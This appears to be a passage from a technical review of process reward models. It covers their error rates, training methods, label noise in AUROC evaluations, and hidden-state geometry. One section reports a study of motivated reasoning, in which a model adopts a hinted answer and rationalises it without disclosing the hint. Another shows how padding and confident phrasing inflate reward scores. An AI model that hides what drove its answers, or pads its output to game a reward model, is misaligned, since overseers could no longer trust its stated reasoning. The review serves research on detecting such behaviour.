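Their main argument is that false positives do more damage than false negatives. Consider best-of-N selection with a PRM that only accepts or rejects whole traces. Let *p* be the share of sampled traces that are correct, α the chance of accepting a flawed trace and β the chance of rejecting a correct one. With many samples, at least one trace is almost certain to pass, and the chance that the selected trace is correct approaches the share of correct traces among the accepted ones:

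p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α).

Suppose half of the traces are correct. If the PRM accepts every correct trace and half of the flawed ones, 67% of the traces it accepts are correct, and more sampling doesn't raise that share. If it instead rejects half of the correct traces and all of the flawed ones, every trace it accepts is correct, and the false negatives only increase the number of samples needed.

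That holds only when there are no false positives. If both rates are one half, the limit is 0.50, no better than choosing at random, so false negatives also lower the limit in any realistic case. Agrawal and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning, where the weight the trained model gives a step grows exponentially with the step's reward. But the same formula lowers the weight of an underrated correct step by as large a factor as it raises the weight of an overrated wrong one. The case for treating false positives as worse than false negatives is strongest in step-by-step search, where accepting a wrong step can commit the system to a bad branch.

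The PRISM training method gives the PRM a correct and a wrong next step after the same prefix and rewards it for scoring the correct one higher. The loss is −log σ(*d*), where *d* is the correct step's score minus the wrong step's and σ is the sigmoid function. The labels in PRM800K gave about 26,000 such pairs. The researchers made more by using later steps from the same solution as wrong continuations of an earlier prefix, which brought the total to about 220,000. Training started with pairs that the PRM already separated well and moved to pairs with closer scores.

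Retraining the Qwen PRM this way cut the share of wrong steps it accepted on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps it rejected from under 5% to 12.7%. The extra pairs may also have changed what the PRM counts as wrong. For example, "the customer pays $33" would be used as a wrong continuation after step 1 of the shirt trace, even though it is true and only premature. PRISM therefore partly trains a PRM to reject steps that skip ahead.

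On ProcessBench, the gains and losses nearly cancel out. On the MATH problems, the model from the last reported training stage located 72.6% of errors, up from 67.0%, but accepted only 82.0% of correct solutions, down from 91.1%. The F1 averaged over all four sets fell from 73.0 to 72.3, despite the abstract's claim of an improvement on both benchmarks. Results judged by final answers were better in search and best-of-N selection. In reinforcement learning with a small Qwen model, accuracy rose from 31.2% to 42.5% on grade-school problems but fell slightly on two of the other five benchmarks.

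### Rewriting a solution without changing its answer

A PRM can also respond to features of a solution that are unrelated to correctness. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) rewrote solutions in ways meant to preserve their correctness, by inserting redundant restatements, reordering independent steps, or adding phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition". The test set had 4,687 solutions by a Llama model to problems from three benchmarks. The team had the model insert a mistake into half of the solutions it generated. They labeled each solution only by whether its final answer was right.

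This table gives the share of solutions whose score rose by more than 10% after each change:

| PRM | Restatements | Reordering | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The correlation between RLHFlow's scores and correctness was only 0.10 to begin with, so it had little room to fall, which makes RLHFlow look robust. For the other four, the correlation started between 0.38 and 0.43. Restatements lowered it from 0.43 to 0.35 for the Qwen PRM, and reordering lowered it from 0.38 to 0.23 for Math-Shepherd. For a small Llama model asked to judge the solutions directly, the correlation started at 0.34 and fell by at most 0.014.

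If the score for a trace is the mean of its step scores, restatements that score above the mean raise it. Adding *m* steps with mean score *s* to a trace of *k* steps with mean *r* changes the overall mean by (*m* / (*k* + *m*)) × (*s* − *r*). The flawed shirt trace, with its made-up scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, has a mean of 0.68. Two harmless restatements that score 0.95 each raise it to 0.79, although the tax is still wrong. Under the product or the minimum, padding cannot raise the score unless it changes the scores of the original steps, so the weakness comes partly from the rule for combining scores.

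The 10% threshold makes it hard to compare PRMs. A solution that starts at 0.95 cannot rise by 10%, while one that starts at 0.05 needs a change of only 0.005. The reordering results are also uncertain because reordering sometimes made solutions invalid. Three annotators checked 500 rewritten solutions and found that 11.3% of the reordered ones were invalid, compared with 3.6% of those with restatements and 1.1% of those with confident phrases. The team removed the invalid solutions it found, but most rewritten solutions never had a human check. Reordering probably damaged the argument in some of them, which would justify a changed score.

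Shihab and colleagues also tried three simple defences on Math-Shepherd. The best took the lower of the PRM's score and an LLM judge's score, and detected rewritten solutions with an AUROC of 0.72.

### Long traces and other subjects

Most PRMs were trained on short, orderly solutions. Reasoning models first write a long working trace, in which they try approaches, backtrack and correct themselves, and then write a tidy final response. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM to score working traces and final responses from DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini reasoning model on 1,000 problems. The PRM's scores for the two models overlapped heavily on the working traces but were more clearly separated on the final responses.

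This is weak evidence about step errors, because the study had no step labels. It tested whether the PRM's scores distinguish two source models, and two good models should perhaps get similar scores. A second experiment is more informative. The team used each of several PRMs to pick 1,000 training examples from 59,000 Gemini traces, then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on each selection and evaluated its final answers.

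| How the examples were chosen | MATH, 500 problems | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.4% | 34.8% |
| Math-Shepherd, working traces | 67.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen PRM 72B, working traces | 77.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen PRM 72B, final responses | 77.8% | 40.9% |
| By human curators | 78.8% | 41.4% |

Math-Shepherd did no better than chance. The large Qwen PRM came close to the human curators even when it scored the working traces. That is better than Zou and colleagues' conclusion that current PRMs are not ready for such traces suggests. Scoring the final responses worked slightly better.

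Any method that needs every step score to be right will fail more often on longer traces. If a PRM wrongly rejects 4.6% of correct steps and its mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one step in 38% of correct ten-step traces and in 76% of correct thirty-step traces. Real mistakes cluster, so the true figures are lower, but they still grow with length.

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives this as one reason why PRMs lost their advantage outside mathematics, along with noise in step labels produced by LLMs. It compared outcome and process models across 14 domains, each in a direct-scoring and a generative version. The generative outcome model was the most robust, with gains in every domain. The two direct-scoring models performed about equally well, and the generative process model was not competitive. The paper judged solutions by their final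 answers, so the result concerns choosing a good solution and does not show that outcome models are better at finding wrong steps.

### Where humans disagree

Some apparent PRM errors are disputes about the label. Humans score 83.8 on PRMBench, so careful readers also disagree with some of the benchmark's labels. Raters in the grade-school study by Uesato and colleagues often disagreed with each other.

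ProcessBench keeps a solution only if three experts, out of at most five, gave it the same label. This makes the labels more trustworthy but removes the ambiguous solutions. A PRM's F1 therefore measures its performance on mistakes that experts can agree about, and is weak evidence of its performance on the rest.

Annotators in the check by Shihab and colleagues agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But their task was easier than locating an error, since they judged only whether a rewritten solution kept its answer and still made sense.

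### PRMs that estimate their own reliability

An ordinary PRM gives the same kind of number whether it has good grounds for a score or is close to guessing. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, train a model called BetaPRM to output two numbers per step. One, μ, is the usual estimate of the continuation value. The other, κ, controls how tightly the model's belief is concentrated around that estimate. The standard deviation of the belief is

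σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

With μ = 0.80, a κ of 3 gives a standard deviation of 0.20, and a κ of 63 gives 0.05.

The training data record how many of 16 continuations from each prefix succeeded. A standard PRM is trained to match the observed fraction. BetaPRM is instead trained to maximise the probability that its predicted distribution gives to the observed count, so its loss is higher for a confident wrong estimate than for a tentative wrong one. An extra penalty discourages high κ when μ is far from the observed fraction.

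Li and colleagues tested the method on problems that combine images and text. When choosing among 16 solutions, they lowered a solution's score for each highly uncertain step. This raised average final-answer accuracy across four benchmarks by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over a standard PRM, depending on which of four base models they used. They also used the uncertainty to decide when to stop sampling and which prefixes to continue. This used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than always sampling 16 full solutions and slightly improved accuracy.

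The gain almost disappears when measured against human step labels. BetaPRM's F1 for error detection was between 0.6 points lower and 1.2 points higher than the standard PRM's, depending on the base model. This would be expected from its training target, since κ describes confidence about how continuations will end. In the shirt example with cancelling errors, BetaPRM could correctly predict, with high confidence, that the false multiplication leads to the right answer 95% of the time.

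## Using a process reward model's scores as reference labels

Human step labels are expensive and rollouts take a lot of compute, so researchers often use an existing PRM as an oracle, scoring every step of their traces and treating the scores as the truth. They usually turn the scores into labels by choosing a cut-off. With the made-up scores used earlier (0.95, 0.90 and 0.20), a cut-off of 0.5 labels step 3 of the shirt trace wrong, while a cut-off of 0.15 labels every step correct. The meaning of the labels also depends on what the PRM was trained to predict. Math-Shepherd's scores, for example, estimate continuation value, even if a later paper calls them "step quality".

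### A large PRM in place of human labellers

Lightman and colleagues wanted to compare step labels with outcome labels on the same solutions, which their main experiment did not do. Human labels for several new datasets would have cost too much, so they used their largest PRM, trained on the human labels in PRM800K, to label solutions written by a much smaller model. The small models had about 1/200 of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

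Lightman and colleagues sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and trained three series of small reward models on them. One series learned from a large process reward model's (PRM's) step labels, one from the large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions, and one from an automatic check of the final answer. Each small model then chose among 500 solutions per problem and was scored on whether the chosen answer was right. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. The large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions also worked better than the answer check, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the answer check accepting solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

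The team used the same oracle to estimate how much they gained by labelling "convincing" wrong-answer solutions. A small selector model scored 1,000 solutions per problem. The team filled 80% of each training set with the highest-scoring wrong-answer solutions and the rest with the highest-scoring solutions that remained. Based on the slopes of fitted lines, this method used labels about 2.6 times as efficiently as random selection. Retraining the selector along the way made the process unstable and did not improve results.

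This design avoids circularity because the large PRM supplied only the training labels, while the evaluation used final answers. The same PRM supplied the step labels and the whole-solution labels, so a stronger teacher cannot explain why one type of label worked better than the other.

The paper also claims that a large reward model can reliably approximate human supervision for smaller ones. The experiment doesn't measure how good the approximation is, because none of the small models learned from human labels. The large PRM also learned from a large model's solutions, and a small model may make different mistakes. Final answers don't show whether the small PRMs can find wrong steps. Agreement with the large PRM wouldn't show this either, because a small PRM that copied all of its mistakes would still agree with it perfectly.

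### Scores that decide when to ask for help

A PRM can also be used to flag steps that may have gone wrong, which requires less of its scores. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) study whether a model can repair its reasoning by asking questions. A "student" model works on a problem and can ask a "teacher" for help, which in most runs is the same model. In the adaptive version, the system considers asking only at steps where the 7B Qwen PRM gives a low score.

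The student then drafts several questions. For each one, a probe takes the student's hidden states before and after the question and predicts how often continuations will reach the right answer. If the lowest prediction is 0.6 or less, the system sends the question with the highest prediction to the teacher, and the student uses the reply to rewrite the step. The probe was trained on rollouts, so its reference labels are continuation values. The PRM's scores only determine which steps to examine, and its mistakes do not enter the probe's training labels.

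With the PRM alarm, the system asked questions in 14.0% of cases, and the student's majority answer without help was wrong in 51.4% of those. When the system ran the check every five steps, it asked questions in 29.4% of cases, and that answer was wrong in only 29.7% of them. Low PRM scores therefore help find traces that are likely to go wrong. They may still be poor step labels. A flagged trace that ends in the right answer could contain a real mistake or be a false alarm, and the study has no step labels to tell these apart.

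False alarms also lower accuracy. In the adaptive version, when all five unaided attempts had agreed on the right answer, asking a question lowered accuracy by 13.8 percentage points. When all five had agreed on a wrong answer, asking raised accuracy by 19.3 points, but there were only 28 such cases. Across all cases where the system asked, the average gain was 0.22 points.

The probe was only moderately informative, as its predictions correlated with correctness at 0.24 to 0.33 for three Qwen3 models. Its calibration is hard to judge because the paper gives inconsistent Brier scores (the average squared error of a probability forecast) for the same models, ranging from 0.121 to 0.157 in the text and from 0.195 to 0.209 in the appendix.

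### Correlation with the final answer

In *RL of Thoughts*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2025) train a network with only 2,566 parameters to choose what an LLM does next: reason one step further, decompose the problem, debate several plans, refine the last step or give the answer. The reward for each choice is the score that Math-Shepherd, a PRM, gives the reasoning so far. They try to validate this reward by calculating the correlation between the score after each step and the correctness of the final answer.

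| Score after | MATH | GPQA (science) | StrategyQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.199 | 0.184 | 0.157 |
| Step 2 | 0.222 | 0.213 | 0.195 |
| Step 3 | 0.236 | 0.215 | 0.202 |
| Step 4 | 0.240 | 0.228 | 0.218 |

The positive correlations are too weak and too ambiguous to confirm Hao and colleagues' claim that the PRM measures the quality of intermediate steps, even outside mathematics. An ordinary correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes. The check also uses the final answer as its reference, and Math-Shepherd was trained to predict the chance of reaching that answer. A positive result therefore shows that some of this training carried over to new problems, but it provides no information about local validity.

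Differences in difficulty between problems could produce the whole correlation. Suppose half the problems are easy, and the model solves 70% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. A PRM that gave 0.8 to every step on an easy problem and 0.4 to every step on a hard one would reach a correlation of 0.20 without distinguishing any two steps of the same trace. The measured correlations fit this explanation fairly well, since on MATH the correlation after step 1 is already 83% of the correlation after step 4. A fairer check would compare traces of the same problem, and a check of step quality would need step labels.

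The usefulness of a reward is weak evidence too. Hao and colleagues trained the network with several other reward sources and measured its average accuracy on three benchmarks with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the model answers directly) | 63.9% |
| ORM | 69.1% |
| Math-Shepherd with random noise added | 70.7% |
| Math-Shepherd | 72.2% |
| Qwen PRM, 7 billion parameters | 72.8% |

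On ProcessBench, the Qwen PRM's average F1 is more than twice Math-Shepherd's (73.5 against 31.5), but here it scores only 0.6 points higher. A large difference in the ability to find wrong steps can therefore almost disappear in a test based on final answers.

### Scores compared among wrong answers

A PRM's scores may be too high overall and still rank traces usefully. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, build a training method called PROGRS on this idea. For each problem, the model being trained writes a group of traces, and the basic reward depends on how each trace's final answer compares with the rest of the group. PROGRS adds a bonus from a PRM. For a trace with a wrong answer, the bonus depends on

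centred score = trace's PRM score − mean PRM score of the group's wrong-answer traces.

Traces with right answers keep their raw scores. In the paper's example, the model has to find the largest value of a fraction in four variables. It assumes that all four are equal and gets 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The argument reads well, and the PRM gives it 0.736. Subtracting 0.643, the mean for the group's wrong-answer traces, gives a centred score of 0.093.

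In one test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and eight traces per problem, training without the PRM gave 68.4% accuracy on the 500 MATH problems. Adding uncentred PRM scores lowered accuracy to 67.8%, while the full PROGRS method raised it to 74.9%. On the AMC 2023 competition problems, uncentred scores raised accuracy from 48.8% to 54.0%, and centring them raised it to 59.0%. With a seven-billion-parameter model, though, a baseline without a PRM beat PROGRS on the AMC problems, 66.0% to 57.0%.

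Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centring leaves the average training update unchanged and only reduces its noise. That would be roughly true if they subtracted the same number from every trace's score in the group. They subtract it only from the scores of wrong-answer traces, so right-answer traces keep a bonus that wrong ones lose on average. This bonus acts as an extra reward for the right final answer, and some of the improvement may come from it rather than from the PRM's information about steps. When they subtracted the whole group's mean from every trace's score, using four traces per problem, MATH accuracy was 63.8%, against 74.1% for PROGRS.

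Centring removes only the error that all wrong-answer traces share, so the fluent trace above still gets a higher reward than the average wrong trace. The method also lowers the score of traces whose step scores fluctuate. For the shirt trace, this penalty would reduce the mean from 0.68 to 0.42 because the PRM detected the mistake in step 3. A trace whose mistake the PRM did not detect would have steady scores and keep nearly all of its reward.

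### What random label errors do to an AUROC

Suppose a researcher uses a PRM's labels as the reference for testing how well an internal measure, such as a probe's output, separates correct steps from wrong ones. Let α be the share of steps labelled correct that are really wrong, and β the share of steps labelled wrong that are really correct. Assume for now that the labelling errors are independent of the measure, meaning that among truly correct steps, the mislabelled ones have the same distribution of values on the measure as the others, and likewise among truly wrong steps.

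The observed AUROC compares pairs of steps, one labelled correct and one labelled wrong. Each pair falls into one of four cases. The last two columns use α = 0.10, β = 0.30 and a true AUROC *A* of 0.90.

| Which labels are wrong | Share of pairs | Example share | Chance of the expected order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − α)(1 − β) | 0.63 | *A* = 0.90 |
| Only the "wrong" label (both steps are correct) | (1 − α)β | 0.27 | 0.50 |
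| Only the "correct" label (both steps are wrong) | α(1 − β) | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Both | αβ | 0.03 | 1 − *A* = 0.10 |

Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives 0.567 + 0.135 + 0.035 + 0.003 = 0.74. In general, the terms simplify to

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

An excellent measure therefore looks mediocre against these labels, and even a perfect one would score only 0.80. Two measures keep their order, but the gap between them shrinks. For example, true values of 0.90 and 0.80 become 0.74 and 0.68.

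The values of α and β depend on how common wrong steps are. On PRMBench, the smaller Qwen PRM accepted 69.3% of wrong steps and rejected 4.6% of correct ones. At those rates, if one step in five were wrong, α would be 0.15 and β would be 0.37, and a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear as 0.69. If only one step in twenty were wrong, most rejected steps would be correct, so β would rise to 0.74 and the observed AUROC would fall to 0.59. Unlike an AUROC computed from accurate labels, one computed from a PRM's labels depends on the share of wrong steps. The same measure can therefore seem to fail on easy problems, where few steps are wrong, and work on hard ones.

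### Errors shared by the PRM and the measure

Real labelling errors are rarely independent of the measure. Suppose an internal measure responds only to whether a step is fluently written, and fluency has nothing to do with correctness. Its true AUROC is 0.5. Suppose also that the PRM is fairly good at finding errors but more lenient toward fluent steps. These are made-up counts for 1,000 steps:

| Style | Correct steps | Accepted by the PRM | Wrong steps | Accepted by the PRM |
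|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 400 | 380 | 100 | 70 |
| Clumsy | 400 | 300 | 100 | 30 |

Of the 780 steps that the PRM accepts, 58% are fluent, compared with 23% of the 220 that it rejects. The fluency measure therefore has an AUROC of about 0.67 against the PRM's labels, even though it contains no information about correctness.

False agreement can also come from sources other than fluency. Some PRMs give higher scores to restatements or confident phrases, and some tend to give the final step the lowest score. Hidden states also vary with a step's position and length, so a measure that tracks position could agree with a PRM that scores final steps low simply because both depend on position.

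An observed AUROC can thus be too low because of random errors or too high because of shared ones, and we cannot tell from the AUROC alone which effect is larger. Some scores, however, are too high to occur without shared errors. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.30, no measure can exceed 0.80 if the errors are independent of it. If a measure scores 0.85, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, it must share some of the PRM's errors.

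### A PRM built from the model being tested

A PRM and the model being tested are most likely to share errors when the PRM began as a copy of that model. A probe that predicts the PRM's scores from the original model's hidden states is then partly predicting the output of a retrained copy, so close agreement would be unsurprising even on steps where both are wrong. If the original model treats a tax on the old price as normal, its hidden states at step 3 of the shirt trace may look the same as at a correct step, and the PRM may accept step 3 for the same reason.

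In their larger experiment, Rezaei Ravari and colleagues use Qwen2.5-Math-7B to write the traces and a PRM from the same Qwen2.5-Math family to score them. This is reasonable when the scores serve as a reward, since final answers show whether training worked. But because the two models are closely related, they would give weak evidence in a test of whether hidden states track step quality.

The steps where human labellers disagree with the PRM are the most informative about what a probe trained on the PRM's scores has learned. If the probe agrees with the PRM on those steps, it has learned to imitate the PRM, but if it agrees with the humans, the hidden states contain information about correctness that the PRM's scores lack. Imitation can still be useful when the goal is only to approximate the PRM with less compute.

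### What the text cannot reveal

Text-based labels cannot capture some facts about reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, study motivated reasoning, in which a model adopts an answer because of a hint and then argues for it without mentioning the hint. They gave three open models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer presented as the model's own, or a tag marking one choice as correct.

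The labels come from comparing the model's answers with and without the hint. A response is "motivated" if the model switches to the hinted choice, and "aligned" if it gives the hinted choice in both cases. In the shirt problem, a model told that an expert favours $33 could write the same flawless solution whether or not it had needed the hint. A PRM should accept every step, so a hidden-state measure that detected the hint's influence would appear wrong when tested against the PRM.

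Mirtaheri and Belkin trained non-linear probes on the hidden states and removed traces that openly mentioned the hint. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning separated motivated from aligned responses better than GPT-5-nano, a small general LLM that read the full trace. The advantage was clear for Qwen and Gemma models and smaller for a Llama model. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano with the whole trace. These early probes had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.82 on the harder task of separating motivated responses from all others.

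Another test traced information about the hint through the reasoning. In one middle layer of the Qwen model, a probe identified the hinted choice with 99% accuracy at the start, when the model had just read the hint. Midway through, accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. It rose to 95% near the end, when the model was about to answer.

This is good evidence that hidden states can reveal influences that a reader misses, but the comparison favours the probes. They learned from thousands of labelled examples with the same kinds of hint, while GPT-5-nano had only a description of the task. A stronger reader might also do better, and the study did not test a PRM. The labels may also correlate with correctness. If a model is usually right without a hint, most aligned responses are right and most motivated ones are wrong, so a probe that detected wrong or uncertain answers would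 also do well. When the answer is wrong, the written argument often contains a mistake that a good PRM could find. Text is insufficient in principle only for identifying why the model gave its answer.

### Checking the reference

The most direct remedy is to have people label a subset of the steps and calculate the AUROC on those labels. These labels also give estimates of the PRM's error rates, α and β, which can be used to correct the AUROC on the full dataset. Suppose people check 100 steps that the PRM labelled correct and 100 that it labelled wrong, and find that 10 and 30 of those labels, respectively, are mistaken. An observed AUROC of 0.74 would then be corrected to 0.90, but uncertainty about the error rates alone gives a 95% range of about 0.84 to 0.99. With 400 checks of each, the range narrows to about 0.87 to 0.94.

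The correction assumes that the PRM's errors are independent of the measure's. One can test this by calculating the AUROC directly on the human labels, weighted to match the full dataset. If the result is well below the corrected value, the PRM and the measure probably share errors. Human labellers also make mistakes, but theirs are less likely to follow the error patterns of one neural network.

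Using several PRMs helps if they fail on different steps. Suppose one step in five is wrong, and two PRMs each accept half of the wrong steps and reject 5% of the correct ones. Using one PRM gives α = 0.12 and β = 0.29. If their errors are independent, keeping only the steps on which they agree lowers these to 0.06 and 0.04, but it also discards half of the wrong steps, probably the harder half. If the two PRMs make identical mistakes, using both lowers neither α nor β.

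PRMs are more likely to fail on different steps if they have different base models and different sources of labels. The version of Math-Shepherd that Hao and colleagues used is based on a Mistral model and was trained on labels from rollouts, so it differs from the Qwen PRM in both respects. Some disagreement between the two would be legitimate, though, because continuation value and local validity are different targets.

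Where formal checks apply, they avoid learned biases. A calculator can show that "10% of $40 is $3" is false, and Lean can check a proof written in its formal language. But these checks cover only the statement they are given. In step 3 of the shirt trace, a calculator would confirm that "10% of $40 is $4". To catch the mistake, a person or program must first translate the problem into a formal statement that the tax applies to the reduced price, and an error in that translation makes the label wrong.

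## What internal geometry is and what would show that it tracks step quality

Even when every step label is accurate, a hidden-state measure can agree with the labels for reasons unrelated to reasoning quality, such as how late a step comes in the trace. The measure tracks step quality only if it still agrees with the labels after researchers account for position, length, wording and difficulty.

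### From a trace to a trajectory

Researchers first choose a layer and reduce each step to a single vector. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averages the final-layer states of all the tokens in a step. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) uses the state just before the model writes each "Step" marker. The resulting vectors y_1, y_2, …, y_T form the trajectory.

Averaging mixes everything in a step, so in step 3 of the shirt trace, the wrong tax and the correct addition would go into the same vector. The state at the step's last token can carry information from the whole step, but that token is often a full stop or a line break, and the model also uses its state to predict what comes next. A result for one of these vectors may therefore not hold for the other.

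Some papers use "trajectory" for other paths. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues, 2026) treats every token as a point, which gives hundreds of points per trace. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) follows tokens from layer to layer, so even a single token has a path.

### Measuring a path

Suppose that hidden states had two numbers instead of 3,584, and that the three steps of the shirt trace were at (0,0), (3,0) and (3,4). Let Δ_t = y_{t+1} − y_t be the move from step *t* to the next step, and let ‖·‖ be the length of a vector. The common measures are then:

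| Measure | Formula | Value for this path |
|---|---|---|
| Net displacement | ‖y_T − y_1‖ | 5 |
| Path length | ‖Δ_1‖ + … + ‖Δ_{T−1}‖ | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| Directness | Displacement / path length | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 |
| Turning angle θ_t | arccos(Δ_{t−1} · Δ_t / (‖Δ_{t−1}‖ ‖Δ_t‖)) | 90° |
| Curvature | 2 sin θ_t / ‖y_{t+1} − y_{t−1}‖ | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Effective dimension | Fewest principal components that cover a share ρ of the variance | 2 for ρ = 0.9 |

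The curvature in the table is Menger curvature, which is one divided by the radius of the circle through three consecutive points, here 2.5. Doubling every coordinate halves the curvature but leaves the directness and the angle unchanged, so curvature values from models or layers with different scales cannot be compared directly.

Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the points vary along them. In the example, the first covers 78% of the variance. The effective dimension is therefore 1 if ρ is 0.75 and 2 if ρ is 0.9. It cannot exceed T − 1, so a short trace always has a low effective dimension.

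Masoomi and colleagues point out that the mean velocity, the average of all the moves, equals (y_T − y_1)/(T − 1), because the intermediate points cancel. It therefore depends only on the endpoints and the number of steps, not on the path between them.

A path of *m* equally long moves in random directions in a high-dimensional space has a directness of about 1/√m. That is 0.5 after four moves and 0.2 after 25, so directness falls as traces get longer, even if nothing else about them changes.

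If the points are unrelated, the typical turning angle is 120° (a cosine of −0.5) rather than 90°, because a move away from an outlying point usually leads back toward the others. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, measured an average cosine of about −0.4 between successive token-to-token moves in two Llama models, across law, science, code and mathematics. Anderson interprets this as a universal oscillation in how transformers reason, but unrelated points would give nearly the same value, so the result is weak evidence for any special dynamics.

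### Reasoning as a flow

Zhou and colleagues propose that a model's representation moves along a smooth curve as it processes an argument. They call this a flow. In their account, the topic and language of the text mostly determine where the curve lies, while its logic determines the velocity (the direction and size of each move). They assume the curve is smooth but cannot fully test this, since text comes in discrete pieces.

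GPT-5 wrote 30 abstract deductions of 8 to 16 lines, then rewrote each one for 20 topics in four languages, so that logic could be separated from subject matter. For example, "A implies B" became "If moisture converges over the city, then thunderclouds develop" in the weather version and a rule about a firm's interest payments in the finance version. Six models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters processed the resulting 2,430 passages.

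The team then compared passages line by line. For position and velocity the similarity is the mean cosine, and for curvature it is the correlation between the two sequences of curvature values. These are the results for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| What the two passages share | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical structure | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
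| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Logical structure, but with shuffled lines | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Position depends mainly on language, while velocity and curvature are most similar between passages with the same logical structure. The other five models show the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn logical structure beyond the surface of the text.

However, the experiment doesn't fully separate logic from surface form. Each rewrite had to keep the same lines in the same order, so all versions of a deduction have their "if … then" sentences in the same places, and their conclusions often cite the same line numbers ("From [1] and [5]"). A measure sensitive only to sentence type could produce similar results. Shuffling the lines doesn't rule this out, because it also pairs sentences of different types.

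The results also provide no evidence about step quality, because the deductions were all meant to be valid, which left no wrong steps to detect. Zhou and colleagues say they cannot relate their measures to accuracy because the models only read the passages and wrote no reasoning of their own. *Truth as a Trajectory* similarly criticises the analysis as largely theoretical and focused on idealised logic. A more relevant test would replace one valid line in each deduction with an invalid one of the same form and length, then check whether velocity or curvature changes at that line.

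### Four different claims

Papers on hidden states and reasoning often run together four claims:

- A trained probe can decode the step label from the hidden states.
- A simple geometric measure, such as directness or curvature, correlates with the label.
- The relation holds for models and tasks that played no part in finding it.
- The model uses the information when it reasons.

A successful probe doesn't imply that any simple geometric measure will work. Moving or rotating a whole trajectory changes the location of its points but leaves its length, angles and curvature the same, so a probe could pick up differences in location that those measures miss. Curvature can also pick up differences that a probe misses, because it is computed from three points and a probe usually takes only one as input.

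Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing its hidden states and observing the effect. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this with two models on 25 tasks. They ran each question once with written reasoning and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They then copied the hidden state of each reasoning token, one at a time, into the last position of the answer-only prompt. They labelled a state "recovering" if the model then gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't. The labels are therefore based on the final answer after copying and don't measure whether a step is valid.

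Linear probes distinguished the two kinds of state on new questions, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes also partly transferred to new tasks. For each model, a probe trained on one task scored above chance on another in 587 of 600 task pairs, although Llama's average AUROC was only 0.71 for tasks of the same type and 0.65 for tasks of different types.

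The team then built a direction for each question by subtracting half the mean of its failed states from the mean of its recovering states. Rotating the last state of the answer-only prompt to that direction raised the Llama model's average accuracy from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached with written reasoning. But building the direction requires knowing the right answer, and the direction may partly encode it. When the team averaged the directions across all questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. The pattern that probes can detect across questions is therefore not enough to make the model answer correctly. Even a successful intervention shows only that a hidden state can affect the answer, not that the model relies on it in ordinary reasoning.

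### Step number as a shortcut

Many datasets count every step after the first mistake as wrong, so a step's position alone helps predict its label. Suppose there are ten traces of ten steps each, with the first mistake at step 1 in one trace, at step 2 in another, and so on up to step 10. Step 1 is then wrong in only one trace, while step 10 is wrong in all ten.

| Step number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
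|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Correct steps | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

There are 55 wrong steps and 45 correct ones, so the AUROC compares 55 × 45 = 2,475 pairs. Suppose that a detector uses the step number as its score, with a higher number meaning "more likely wrong". A pair counts as 1 if the wrong step has the higher number and as 0.5 if the numbers are equal. The five wrong steps at position 5, for example, each beat the 30 correct steps at positions 1 to 4 and tie with the five at position 5, which gives 5 × (30 + 2.5) = 162.5. Adding up all ten positions gives 2,062.5, and

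AUROC = 2,062.5 / 2,475 ≈ 0.83.

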